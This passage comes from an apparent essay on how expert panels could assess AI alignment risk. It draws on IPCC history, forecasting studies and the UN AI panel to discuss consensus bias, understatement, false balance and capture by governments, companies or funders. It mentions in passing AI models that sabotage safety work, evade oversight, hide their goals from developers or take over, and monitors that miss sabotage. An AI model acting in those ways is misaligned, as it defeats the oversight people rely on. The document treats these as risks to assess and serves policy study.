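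The two groups' forecasts were much closer for longer periods. The organisers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population and a severe drop in well-being. The median concerned participant put the chance of at least one of these happening in the next thousand years at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%. But the concerned put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, so these answers are useful mainly as descriptions of what people imagine.

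Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to general outlook. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and took as their starting point the many animal species that died out after humans arrived. This explanation fits what participants wrote, but the study didn't measure how much of the gap came from outlook. The best near-term question leaves about 95% of the gap unexplained, and some of that could also come from evidence nobody asked about.

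The two groups' forecasts also show why someone can be right about AI's abilities and wrong about misalignment. Sceptics and concerned participants gave almost the same chance (90% and 88%) that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100. They disagreed about whether such systems would develop goals that led them to kill people, and whether society would stop them in time. Sceptics gave a higher chance than concerned participants (20% against 10%) that AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030, and neither group would have changed its estimated chance of catastrophe much if it did.

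The forecasting record still has some bearing on risk. Several sceptics relied partly on the argument that AI would not become dangerous enough to wipe out humanity by 2100. One said their view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd century or later. Faster progress than expected weakens that argument, so a panel could reasonably ask anyone who relied on it to reconsider. Faster progress does much less to weaken the argument that AI systems would have no reason to kill everyone.

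The project did much more to identify the sources of the disagreement than to resolve it. At the start, the organisers knew that one group's forecast was 0.1% and the other's was 25%. By the end, they knew that both groups expected very capable AI this century but disagreed about its goals, how quickly it would gain power and how well people would respond. They also learned that the gap might matter less for policy than it seems. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 32%. One participant thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of such an event in the same way as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

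## Does the search for consensus hide disagreement or understate danger?

Unlike the sceptics and the concerned participants in that project, the members of an assessment panel have to write a joint report. If every member has to accept the text, the quickest way to finish is to leave out whatever they still disagree about. This is consensus bias, in which a process that rewards agreement leads people to drop or hide their differences. Critics also accuse scientific panels of conservatism, a tendency to understate findings that are extreme, new or hard to quantify. A report can have both faults, but a panel can also obscure its disagreements without understating the danger.

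### How a panel reaches agreement

According to IEEE Spectrum, IPCC authors sometimes omit hotly debated items to get their main points across. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) describes an apparent example. The IPCC's 2001 summary gave a figure for how much the West Antarctic ice sheet might add to sea level after 2100. New observations then showed that computer models of the ice sheet were inadequate, and scientists were becoming less sure that it was stable. Yet the 2007 summary on physical science did not mention West Antarctica. Oppenheimer and colleagues presume that the summary's authors could not agree on what to write.

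A panel can also cover a subject but word its claim vaguely, as the International AI Safety Report does with "some experts" and "others". Suppose ten members estimate the chance that a safeguard will fail within five years. One answers 10%, six answer 40% and three answer 70%. All ten could agree that the chance is at least 10% and at most 70%, and a report that gave both figures would be imprecise but accurate. Giving only the 10% would make the safeguard look safer than nine members believe it is, while giving only the 70% would make it look more likely to fail than seven believe. Requiring unanimity therefore makes a report vague, but it leads to understatement only when something else makes the panel keep the low figure and drop the high one.

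Deference to senior members is harder to document because it leaves few traces in a published text. In 1978 John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) recalls that people treated the scientists who called Mercer's warning alarmist as more authoritative, although it was not obvious who was right. Junior members of a panel might well side with whoever has that sort of authority. Anonymous answers would help, but they don't remove the pressure to agree with the majority. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware test, the one simulated expert with the right answer had no reputation or career to protect, but still gave up that answer because it was an outlier.

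Panels can also reach agreement by narrowing the question. The Singapore Consensus records agreement on what to study, which is much easier to reach than agreement on how dangerous AI is. An alignment panel that considered only behaviour laboratories have already observed would probably agree on a great deal, but readers might not notice that it had left out the threats they most wanted to know about.

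A unanimous text is therefore hard to interpret. In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, the geographer Mike Hulme notes that philosophers distinguish between what a group accepts collectively and what each member believes. Twenty people can jointly accept a sentence that none of them would have written. Hulme also cites the philosopher Boaz Miller, who proposes that a consensus is good evidence of knowledge when the experts share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence point the same way, and the people who agree come from varied social backgrounds. Alignment research currently does badly on all three conditions, since its researchers dispute what counts as evidence, much of their data comes from a few companies' models, and many of them belong to the same small networks.

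### Consensus conferences in medicine

From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health ran a large programme of consensus conferences on medical treatments and tests. The panellists at each conference had not taken a public side on the question. They listened to researchers for about two days, drafted a statement and presented it at the end. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, who studied the programme, argued that most conferences took place after researchers had already largely agreed, so they publicised a consensus more than they created one. The institutes said they ended the programme because many other organisations were by then reviewing medical evidence. Systematic reviews, which follow written rules for finding and weighing studies, had taken over much of the work.

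Another philosopher, Jacob Stegenga, proposes that a consensus conference should consider all the available evidence, judge it by several relevant standards, and bring the participants' assessments closer together. He thinks participants can readily do the first two but find the third harder. If so, a panel can do most of its job well and still disagree, and an organiser who treats disagreement as a failure will be tempted to hide it.

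The timing problem is worse for alignment than for medicine. If an organiser waits until researchers agree about a threat, developers may already have deployed the system in question. Convening a panel earlier will produce disagreement, which the organiser has to be willing to publish. Bommasani, who wants a consensus process for AI policy, accepts that AI researchers need not agree on everything, and points out that IPCC authors can avoid forcing agreement by using calibrated language and describing alternative interpretations. The history of the IPCC's sea-level projections shows how far these methods help.

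### What the 2007 sea-level range left out

In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. Those figures run from the bottom of the range for the lowest-emissions scenario to the top of the range for the highest. Most of the projected rise came from sea water expanding as it warms. The IPCC assumed that ice would keep flowing from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea at roughly its recent rate.

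There were already signs that it might not. A large section of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica had disintegrated within weeks in 2002, and the glaciers behind it then sped up. In extracts in the magazine Grist, Oppenheimer and colleagues note that ice-sheet models captured neither the collapse nor the way an ice shelf holds glaciers back.

The IPCC disclosed the gap. It calculated in the chapter that if ice flow increased in proportion to warming, the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 cm, to as much as 79 cm. But it thought the process was too poorly understood to judge how likely this was, so it left the increase out of the totals. In the summary, it mentioned the exclusion in a table's column heading and cautioned in one sentence of the text that larger values were possible. The main range was also narrower than the 2001 range and had a lower top, so a reader who looked only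 at the numbers would have concluded that scientists had become more certain and less worried.

Susan Solomon, who helped lead the 2007 report, objected to the criticism in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). She, Alley and colleagues called it misleading to suggest that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. According to the website Skeptical Science's summary of their defence, the report had stated openly that there was no consensus on how much rapid ice loss could add. The report did say this, and a careful reader could find it. But even without new science, its authors could have presented the range as a probable lower bound. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, who interviewed several of them, note that they considered doing so and decided against it.

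Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, trace how successive reports handled the problem.

| IPCC report | Rapid loss of Antarctic ice before 2100 |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Rapid disintegration of West Antarctica is "unlikely" |
| 1995 | The likelihood of a major rise from a collapse is "low" |
| 2001 | Major ice loss is "very unlikely" |
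| 2007 | Nobody can assess the likelihood |
| 2013 | A collapse could add up to several tenths of a metre (medium confidence) |
| 2021 | With faster loss from Greenland, it could add more than a metre under high emissions |

Earlier assessments treated a poorly understood process as improbable. The 2007 assessment was more candid about that ignorance, but its published number left the process out. An alignment panel could repeat the earlier mistake by calling an AI takeover unlikely because nobody has shown exactly how it would happen. It could repeat the 2007 mistake by admitting in the text that it doesn't understand something, then publishing a number that leaves it out.

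People who reuse an assessment's numbers tend to lose its caveats. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that relied on the IPCC's 2013 projections and had no IPCC author on the team. The IPCC authors had meant their "likely" range to have about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value, but four of the five teams took the chance to be 90%. Four also tried to allow for extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one gave the IPCC's warning as the reason. The experts on those teams mostly knew about that danger already, whereas a regulator reading about AI might not know about the dangers a caveat describes.

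### What observations and later reports showed

Early comparisons suggested that the IPCC's projections of sea-level rise were too low. From 1993 to 2006, the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year, while the 2001 report had projected less than 2 mm. The projections look much better over a longer period. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* compares an IPCC projection published in 1996 with 30 years of satellite data. The IPCC had projected a rise of almost 8 cm, and the sea rose by 9 cm. But it had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated something else by about a centimetre. The projections from 2013 have so far been slightly higher than the satellite measurements.

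So the projected totals have been roughly right, but the projections were too low for the least understood part. This doesn't test the 2007 range itself, which is for the 2090s. If ice loss accelerates late in the century, a projection can look accurate for decades and still be far too low.

By 2021, the IPCC had found a better way to present the problem. It combined several probability distributions, each from a different way of modelling the ice sheets, into a probability box. At each percentile, the box runs from the lowest value in any of the distributions to the highest, so a wide box means that the methods disagree.

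This would work for alignment too. Suppose one method implies that a monitoring system misses 2% to 6% of attempted sabotage, and another implies 5% to 20%. Each range runs from that method's 17th percentile to its 83rd. The box runs from 2% to 20%, and each method gives at least a 66% chance that the true figure is inside it. Readers can see how much the result depends on the choice of method, which a single average would hide.

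The IPCC published one box for processes it could project with medium confidence. It gave low confidence to a wider box, which also drew on the ice-sheet elicitation by Bamber and colleagues and on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. It also described a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" in which poorly understood processes combine to add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2021) reported that the IPCC could not rule out a total rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions.

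That is more than three times the highest figure in the 2007 range, but quoting the 2 metres without its conditions is an exaggeration. The 59 cm was the top of a range of model results, whereas the 2 metres is an outcome that could not be ruled out. It also depends on emissions well above those that current policies lead to, as Kopp and colleagues acknowledge, and there is too little research to establish the level of emissions at which the ice would become unstable.

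Publishing both the central range and the extreme case lets officials decide how cautious to be. California's 2018 guidance on sea-level rise advised planners to use the 83rd percentile of projections where they could tolerate some risk, and an extreme scenario where they could tolerate almost none. An alignment panel could likewise publish a storyline in which a model hides its goals from its developers, state the conditions the storyline depends on, and let a regulator decide which uses of AI have to be safe even in that case.

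### Do scientists prefer the less dramatic answer?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, see the 2007 range as part of a wider pattern, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and detachment, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists particularly fear guessing too high, whereas a simple fear of being wrong would make them equally wary of guessing too low.

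Their evidence comes partly from comparing IPCC projections with what happened. Sea level rose and Arctic summer ice shrank faster than projected, while temperatures were broadly in line with projections. The IPCC's views on hurricanes were close to those of a separate expert group. The clearest overestimates were in the first report, from 1990, which projected more warming and a faster rise in sea level than occurred.

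They also describe a case in which scientists were criticized for raising an alarm. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical, and their chemistry was correct, but the late winter was unusually warm and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused them of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In early 2011, after a long spell of extreme cold, an Arctic hole did form, comparable to those seen over Antarctica in some years.

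Brysse and colleagues argue that political pressure can't be the whole explanation, because geologists also resisted the idea that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, even though no industry had a stake in the question. Some geologists openly preferred gradual causes because those were more familiar.

The pattern is suggestive, but the sample is small. The comparisons cover a handful of trends over a couple of decades, several use overlapping data, and ice, which changes quickly, accounts for much of the underestimation. A simpler explanation is that modellers leave out processes they don't understand, and in several prominent cases the missing process made things worse. Oppenheimer and colleagues give the example of ozone models, which for years omitted the chemical reactions that caused the Antarctic hole. Scientists with no wish to avoid alarm would have made the same error. Oppenheimer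 also co-wrote all three of the main critiques discussed here, so they are less independent than they look.

Better evidence would come from comparing what a panel's members privately believed with what the panel published, but little of it exists. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse in an interview that for many climate scenarios scientists' best guesses were more severe than those in the IPCC's reports. Abraham (2013), in *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise*, described a study with a similar result. One scientist's impression and one study are far from proof, but they bear directly on whether the process itself lowers the estimates.

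The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, makes the opposite accusation. Its *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* repeats criticisms that the IPCC's reports are too pessimistic, that pressure to conform marginalises sceptics, and that governments stack the author teams. The charge of pessimism fits the sea-level record badly, since the totals were about right and the ice-sheet estimates were too low. The charge about conformity is harder to dismiss, because Oppenheimer and colleagues make much the same complaint, though they disagree with the institute about which views the pressure removes.

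An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues, more plausibly, that climate science turned from a way of dealing with uncertainty into a campaign against doubt. The 2007 range was probably too confident without being too alarming, because it made both the danger and the uncertainty look smaller than its authors thought they were.

### Which way would an alignment panel lean?

High standards of evidence would push an alignment panel towards understatement. They did so in the review by Uuk and colleagues, which called it "weakly implausible" that models can tell when someone is testing them. Slow drafting makes the problem worse, because a year's delay matters far more for AI than for glaciers.

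In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments that demand too much evidence before regulating will systematically neglect some risks. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for "evidence-based policy" served to delay action and protect industry. They still want policy to rest on evidence, and propose that governments start by making it easier to find, study and debate AI's risks. They set out 15 regulatory goals for doing so.

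The warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels turned out to be right, but the 1992 warning about Arctic ozone did not come true that spring. Someone living through any of these debates would have found it hard to tell whether the warning would prove right. So the precedents show that a demand for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that it usually is one. The proposal to gather evidence is easier to accept, because it would help whether the danger turned out to be large or small.

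A panel should distinguish between a danger that researchers have looked for and not found and one that nobody has been able to study, because "limited evidence" could describe either. If a company has never let outsiders test whether its model would sabotage a safety experiment, the lack of published cases offers little reassurance. The panel can report this gap without recommending what to do about it. How much evidence a government should require before it acts depends on how much harm would come from acting on a danger that isn't real, or from failing to act on one that is, which is for the government to judge.

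A panel of specialists could also overstate the danger. Brysse and colleagues describe restraint as a norm across the sciences, and trace geologists' distaste for catastrophic explanations to the mid-nineteenth century. But alignment is a young field, and many people entered it because they were already worried about catastrophe. People who think the risk is negligible have little reason to specialise in it, so broad agreement among specialists partly reflects who became one. The 2022 forecasting tournament had this problem, since many of its experts had links to the effective altruism movement. Funding could also encourage either caution or alarm. Hansen had the impression that it favoured cautious climate scientists, but a foundation set up to prevent AI disasters may favour alarming results.

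These pressures probably affect different questions. The tournament's AI experts were more worried than the superforecasters, yet they too underestimated how quickly AI would improve, so it would be a mistake to adjust every finding in one direction. When a panel relies on published tests to judge what current models can do, its findings are more likely to be out of date and too mild. Estimates of the chance of a takeover draw on few data and come mainly from members' judgement, so the choice of members (the subject of the next section) could push the result either way.

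Oppenheimer and colleagues suggest replacing some of the IPCC's huge assessments with short reports on particular dangers, written quickly by small groups and "perhaps even by competing teams of experts". This idea is attractive for alignment. One team could consist of researchers who expect current methods to carry over to much stronger models, and the other of researchers who don't. If both read the same evidence and reached the same finding, readers could trust it more than a compromise from a single mixed panel. If they differed, readers would see the full case for each view. The obvious drawback is that alignment has few experts, and two teams would need twice as many.

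### When dissent gets too much room

Publishing every objection creates a different problem, false balance. If 38 of 40 members accept a finding, two reject it, and the panel prints a page from each side, many readers will think the question is open.

Printing the numbers may not be enough to prevent this. In an experiment published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many experts took each side on various questions. Participants who also read a comment from an expert on each side were worse at distinguishing questions on which experts largely agreed from those on which experts were divided.

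Dissent is especially damaging when people expect science to be unanimous. Hulme observes that both defenders and critics of the IPCC often assume that proper reasoning leads everyone to the same conclusion. On that view, a critic only has to produce one qualified dissenter to discredit a finding. But Hulme also sets out the argument that publishing minority views shows the process was fair and can make the majority's findings more credible. Courts publish dissenting opinions and their rulings still stand. According to Hulme, the IPCC's rules allow formal minority reports on its summaries, though hardly anyone has used them.

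The space an alignment assessment gives to dissent should depend on how divided the panel is. A lone objector on whether frontier models often suspect they are being tested could have a short note beside the finding, with the reason and the number of members who share it. The opposing positions on whether a future system will seize control belong in the main text, because there is no settled view to dissent from. Before printing any objection, the panel should check that the objector and the majority are talking about the same claim, since some of the disagreements in the TASTE experiment were misreadings.

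## Who picks the experts, and how could an assessment be captured?

An organiser can shape a panel's findings by choosing its members, even if everyone involved is honest. Capture is more serious. It occurs when a party with a stake in the result controls an assessment's questions, membership or wording. In alignment, that party could be a government, an AI company, a funder or the research community itself.

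### How membership changes the headline

In Field's survey, safety researchers differed sharply from other AI researchers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, but hardly at all on whether safety work wastes time. The table shows what four imaginary panels of 20 would report if each member gave their group's average answer, on Field's scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

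| Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | "Risks are overstated" | "Safety work wastes time" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The first panel would deny that the risks are overstated and the last two would lean towards saying that they are, even though each group's opinions are the same in every panel. Membership hardly affects the answer on safety work. Field's sample was small, and the industry respondents may have little in common with the alignment staff of an AI company, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't predict what a real panel would find. If an organiser publishes each group's answers separately, readers can weight the groups as they think fair.

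### Four ways to find the experts

The most transparent way to define the population is by publications, because anyone can check who qualifies. But a publication rule misses researchers who write mainly blog posts, and it can bring the industry ties of publication venues into the assessment. Bommasani, who wants the NeurIPS conference to lead on scientific consensus, acknowledges that many of its attendees come from companies, that its leaders have industry ties and that it depends heavily on industry funding. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage these ties much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review.

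Nomination brings in people whom a publication count would overlook, but gives power to whoever nominates. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments*, a 2010 review of the IPCC on behalf of national science academies, reported that scientists from developing countries were particularly frustrated. They felt that their governments did not always nominate the best candidates, either because officials didn't know who they were or because politics counted for more than qualifications. Few of the people who gave evidence to the review knew why the IPCC had chosen some authors and not others.

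Self-nomination removes that gatekeeper, and the IPCC uses it to find expert reviewers, who declare their own expertise. Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments*, found that at least 80% of reviewers for the fourth assessment came from developed countries. Self-nomination mostly brings in people with the time and motive to volunteer. In alignment, those may well be the most worried people, as Saeri and colleagues conceded about their own volunteers.

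Random sampling prevents anyone from choosing the experts, but it requires a list of researchers to draw from, and many of those selected may decline. A small random panel can also miss a school of thought. If 10% of researchers hold a view, a random panel of 20 has a 12% chance of including none of them. Random sampling therefore suits a survey of several hundred people better than a panel that has to write a report.

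### What governments removed in 2014

The best-documented case of governments changing an assessment took place in Berlin in April 2014, when delegates from 107 countries met to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on limiting climate change. The draft summary divided countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed how each group's emissions had grown.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) describes what followed. The authors explained that researchers widely used income groups, and that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. Several developing countries replied that income at one point in time ignored history and that a World Bank category had no place in a climate report. A smaller group argued about it over three days. The authors offered to remove the word "income" from the section except in a footnote,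 but some countries rejected that too.

When agreement seemed unlikely, the meeting deleted three figures that used the income groups and one that showed emissions by region. The authors then proposed cutting the related text, since phrases like "some other countries" would have been uninformative. One country suggested at least referring readers to the chapters that contained the analysis. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others objected, and the two most important references were also removed.

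*Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) reports that David Victor, one of the climate report's lead authors, named Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia as the objectors. Some governments feared that the categories would put them at a disadvantage in the coming climate treaty talks. They had reason to worry, because one of the figures attributed less than half of all historical emissions to developed countries, according to Stochastic Trend (2014), the blog of an author of the chapter concerned.

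The section on policy fared even worse. Robert Stavins, another senior author, wrote that it became clear within two hours that governments would approve only text that made none of them uncomfortable. This meant deleting almost 75% of the section.

The authors could still reject any revision that contradicted the underlying report, according to the InterAcademy Council. They used their influence in an argument about a sentence that attributed 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010 to burning fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia wanted to use the period since 1970 and drop the words "fossil fuels". The final sentence kept the finding, attributing about 78% of the growth since 1970 to fossil fuels and industrial processes and adding that the share was similar after 2000.

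So the authors could keep false statements out of the summary, but they couldn't prevent true ones from being removed. An alignment assessment with the same rules would have the same weakness. Suppose its draft summary compared how often models from American and Chinese companies evade oversight. Each government might object, and the panel might replace the comparison with an accurate but less informative statement that rates vary between models.

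Even the report's authors disagree about how much harm the deletions did. The deleted material remained in the chapters and in a technical summary that governments don't edit. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the meeting, argued that the approved summary was still scientifically credible (Pidcock, 2014, *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*). That is a fair defence of what the summary says, but a weaker defence of its omissions, because few officials read the chapters.

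### How governments chose the UN's AI panel

Governments have no say over what the UN's AI panel writes, so their main chance to influence it was the choice of members. In a June 2025 draft of the founding resolution, the United Nations (2025) proposed an open call for candidates alongside nominations by states, with no more than two members of any nationality and no UN employees. More than 2,600 people became candidates. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed them before 40 names went to the General Assembly.

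In February 2026, the Assembly held a single vote on all 40 names. 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The United States objected to the panel's existence, calling it "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The single vote meant Ukraine could not reject that nominee without withholding support from the rest.

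Britain voted for the panel but urged its members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports and handling differences of opinion. The resolution had not set these rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. Developing countries had wanted a bigger role in nominating experts and a modest channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Richer countries opposed any such channel. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had represented the developing countries in negotiations on AI at the UN, so it is an informed account from one side.

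Appointments can also become more political as an institution gets older. Mathiesen's *Saudis, US drive strife inside global climate science body* (2025) reported on a proposal to make an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco an author of the next IPCC assessment. Critics had denounced the proposal as "political capture". Two months later, Mathiesen's *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report* (2025) confirmed that the economist Mustafa Babiker, who had worked for the company for almost two decades, would help lead a chapter. The Saudi government had nominated Babiker, so he had ties to both a company and a government with the same interest. A Saudi spokesperson said the country worked constructively to ensure that IPCC reports reflect rigorous science.

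Something similar could happen in alignment wherever a government sees its AI companies as national champions. A rule that limits the role of company staff would not stop that government from nominating a sympathetic professor.

### What companies control

Estimates of how many alignment researchers work for AI companies depend on who counts as an alignment researcher, but the makeup of recent panels is easier to establish. The Council on Foreign Relations found that four members of the UN panel, a tenth of the total, had their main jobs at large American technology companies. Few of the experts in the Delphi study worked at frontier AI companies, and none of the Safety Report's listed writers came from the three companies that reviewed its drafts.

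On these figures, companies are far from a majority on any of the panels. But they may influence an assessment more through evidence than through votes, because they know how they trained their models and choose which internal tests to publish. Anthropic, for example, supplied the main evidence about whether alignment training carries over to new situations.

Suppose a developer tests a monitoring system ten times and publishes only the six tests in which the system caught nearly all the planted sabotage. Even a panel with no ties to the developer would find six consistent studies and might reasonably describe the evidence as robust. To avoid this mistake, the panel would need to know how many tests the developer had run, and only the developer could tell it.

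Companies can also influence an assessment by reviewing drafts. A reviewer from Anthropic might correct a factual error about how Claude works, or might press the writers to soften an accurate sentence. A reviewer can legitimately attempt either, but readers can't tell which happened unless they can compare the reviewer's comments with the changes to the draft.

Company staff do not always defend their employers. Some of the people quoted most often on how hard alignment remains, including Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, work at Anthropic. Their warnings may be sincere and well informed, but they also support the case for more people and money, which would benefit alignment teams inside and outside companies.

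### Funders and friends

Funders can influence an assessment without asking for any changes to it. A researcher whose salary depends on one foundation may hesitate to conclude that the foundation's favourite threat model is far-fetched, particularly if few others would fund the same work. If a donor wants reassuring results, a researcher may instead hesitate to call a threat plausible.

Funders have been involved in planning existing studies, including the choice of experts. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended many of the "concerned" participants in the adversarial collaboration it funded, and the bank that paid for the Delphi study reviewed its design. There is no evidence that either funder distorted the results. The organisers disclosed both relationships, so outsiders can take them into account.

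Social ties are harder to measure, but many of the forecasting tournament's experts had links to effective altruism, and most of Field's safety researchers came from one fellowship programme. People in such circles share friends and opinions and attend the same conferences, so an organiser who asks them to recommend colleagues will get more people from the same circle.

The field is also so small that panel members would often have to judge their own work or a former colleague's. The InterAcademy Council suggested checking how far each IPCC author would be reviewing their own research or their employer's. If an alignment panel excluded everyone with such a connection, it might have nobody left who understood the experiments. It could more easily ask members not to take part in rating their own papers.

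### Disclosure and recusal

In its current policy, the IPCC (2024) distinguishes a conflict of interest from a bias. A bias is a strongly held point of view, and the IPCC handles it by choosing teams with a balance of perspectives. A conflict exists when someone could gain directly and materially from a report's contents. People can resolve a conflict by, for example, selling the investment that causes it or recusing themselves from the relevant discussions and decisions.

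This distinction is useful for alignment. A professor who is convinced that AI will escape human control has a bias, which a panel can balance by including someone who disagrees. An engineer with shares in an AI company has a conflict if the panel is judging that company's safety method, and adding a critic won't remove it. But the policy covers only current interests, so someone who hopes to work at a company has nothing to disclose until they apply. This is a large gap in alignment because a few companies offer many of the field's most attractive jobs.

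Recusal works best on narrow questions. A Google DeepMind researcher can leave the room while the panel discusses one of Google DeepMind's monitoring tools. If the question is whether monitoring works at all, every company researcher has a stake in the answer, and so do many academics who have built careers on the method.

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors until 2011, and its early experience with one was discouraging. The IPCC (2016) reviewed the system and found that its committee had judged conflicts "on the basis of very limited information". Before the 2015 leadership elections, most of the first candidates to submit forms answered "No" to all three questions, and committee members had to check some candidates' CVs. The IPCC's own elected leaders held 13 of the committee's 15 seats, and the committee needed outside advice to establish that candidates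 should not review their rivals' forms.

The form now has nine headings, with questions about consulting, investments, speaking fees and who pays for travel. According to the IPCC (2026), the committee reviewed 46 forms from elected officers in February 2026 and identified no conflicts. It also found none in the working groups' reports for 2025, the year of Babiker's appointment. The policy requires disclosure of employment at an oil company but doesn't automatically treat it as a conflict, so the committee may have applied the rules correctly. Outsiders can't check, because the forms are confidential and the IPCC destroys them five years after the end of each assessment.

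A perfect record like this could mean that the IPCC's leaders are scrupulous or that the test is too easy to pass. An alignment panel could avoid this ambiguity by publishing short declarations of each member's employer, funders and shareholdings. Some good candidates would refuse to serve on those terms, and they would be hard to replace in a small field.

### Outside review and published comments

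The UN and the IPCC commissioned the InterAcademy Council's review after the IPCC's 2007 report wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The 12-member committee worked for four months and took evidence from more than 400 people. It judged the IPCC successful overall, but found that the IPCC's leaders chose authors without formal criteria. The same leaders chose the editors who were supposed to check that authors responded properly to reviewers, so the review process was not truly independent.

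The IPCC says it responded by adopting the conflict-of-interest policy, term limits for its leaders, a procedure for correcting errors and new guidance on uncertainty. It was less willing to admit outsiders. The committee had recommended an executive committee with three independent members, including people from outside climate science, but the IPCC filled the one it created with its own officers and senior staff. It also rejected an elected executive director and kept an appointed secretary. An outside review can evidently improve an institution's rules, but its leaders still decide which recommendations to accept.

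The glacier error also shows why it is useful to publish reviewers' comments. Before publication, one expert reviewer noticed that the passage contradicted itself, and another cited research suggesting that some of the glaciers were growing. The authors told the second reviewer that they couldn't get the references, and left the claim in. The comments didn't prevent the mistake, but because the IPCC had kept and published them, the review committee could work out exactly how it had happened.

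For one volume of the IPCC's fifth assessment, authors received 19,598 comments on the first draft and 28,544 on the second. Palutikof and colleagues, whose team included two former co-chairs of IPCC working groups, judged the process fit for purpose. They also found that reviewers paid more attention to the beginnings of chapters than later sections. In one chapter's first review, nearly half of the 391 comments came from the IPCC's own support staff. A company with a dozen paid reviewers could easily dominate the comments on a specialised section of an alignment report, though publishing the comments would at least make this visible.

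Published comments reveal little about later pressure. Victor told Howard that hardly any of the 38,000 comments on the 2014 report gave any sign of the fight over country groups. Governments raised their objections in the meeting. The public knows about them because the Earth Negotiations Bulletin had reporters in the room and several authors spoke out. An alignment panel would need a similar record of its final session, showing who asked for each change and what reason they gave.

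### Separating questions from answers

Whoever writes the questions can influence a panel's results without changing its answers. An expert is likely to give a more comforting answer to "Will monitoring catch most attempts at sabotage?" than to "Will at least one serious attempt succeed?", even with the same beliefs. If one group writes the questions and another answers them, neither can easily produce the result it wants.

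The IPCC separates these roles only partly. Governments agree on the outline, scientists write the chapters, and governments then approve the summary. IPCC policy advises people who helped prepare a report not to approve it on behalf of a government. In 2013, the conflict committee recommended that IPCC leaders sit apart from their national delegations during approval sessions. These measures address the appearance of influence as much as influence itself, and there is little evidence on how well they work.

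At the US National Research Council, a standing committee of about 30 academy members oversees how authors respond to reviewers, with staff from outside the units that produce the reports. The InterAcademy Council suggested this as a possible model for the IPCC, but wasn't sure that any scientific body had the capacity to do the same for climate. Alignment is a much smaller subject, so it should be easier to find a body that could do this.

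Separating the question writers from the panel also has drawbacks. Writers who never speak to the panel may ask questions nobody can answer, or miss an ambiguity an expert would spot immediately. The panel should be able to send a question back with a public explanation, but not quietly replace it with a more convenient one.

### What independence would cost

Some IPCC authors who attended the Berlin meeting still defended government approval. Navroz Dubash and two colleagues argued that it distinguishes the IPCC from the many bodies of technical reports, and wanted scientists and officials to talk earlier and more often. Charles Kolstad, another author, was pleased by how much the diplomats cared about the text, although "any diplomat can veto any sentence". Climate negotiators seldom question an approved summary. In *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, Buck,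 Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) see value in the discussions that produce the summary as well as in its text.

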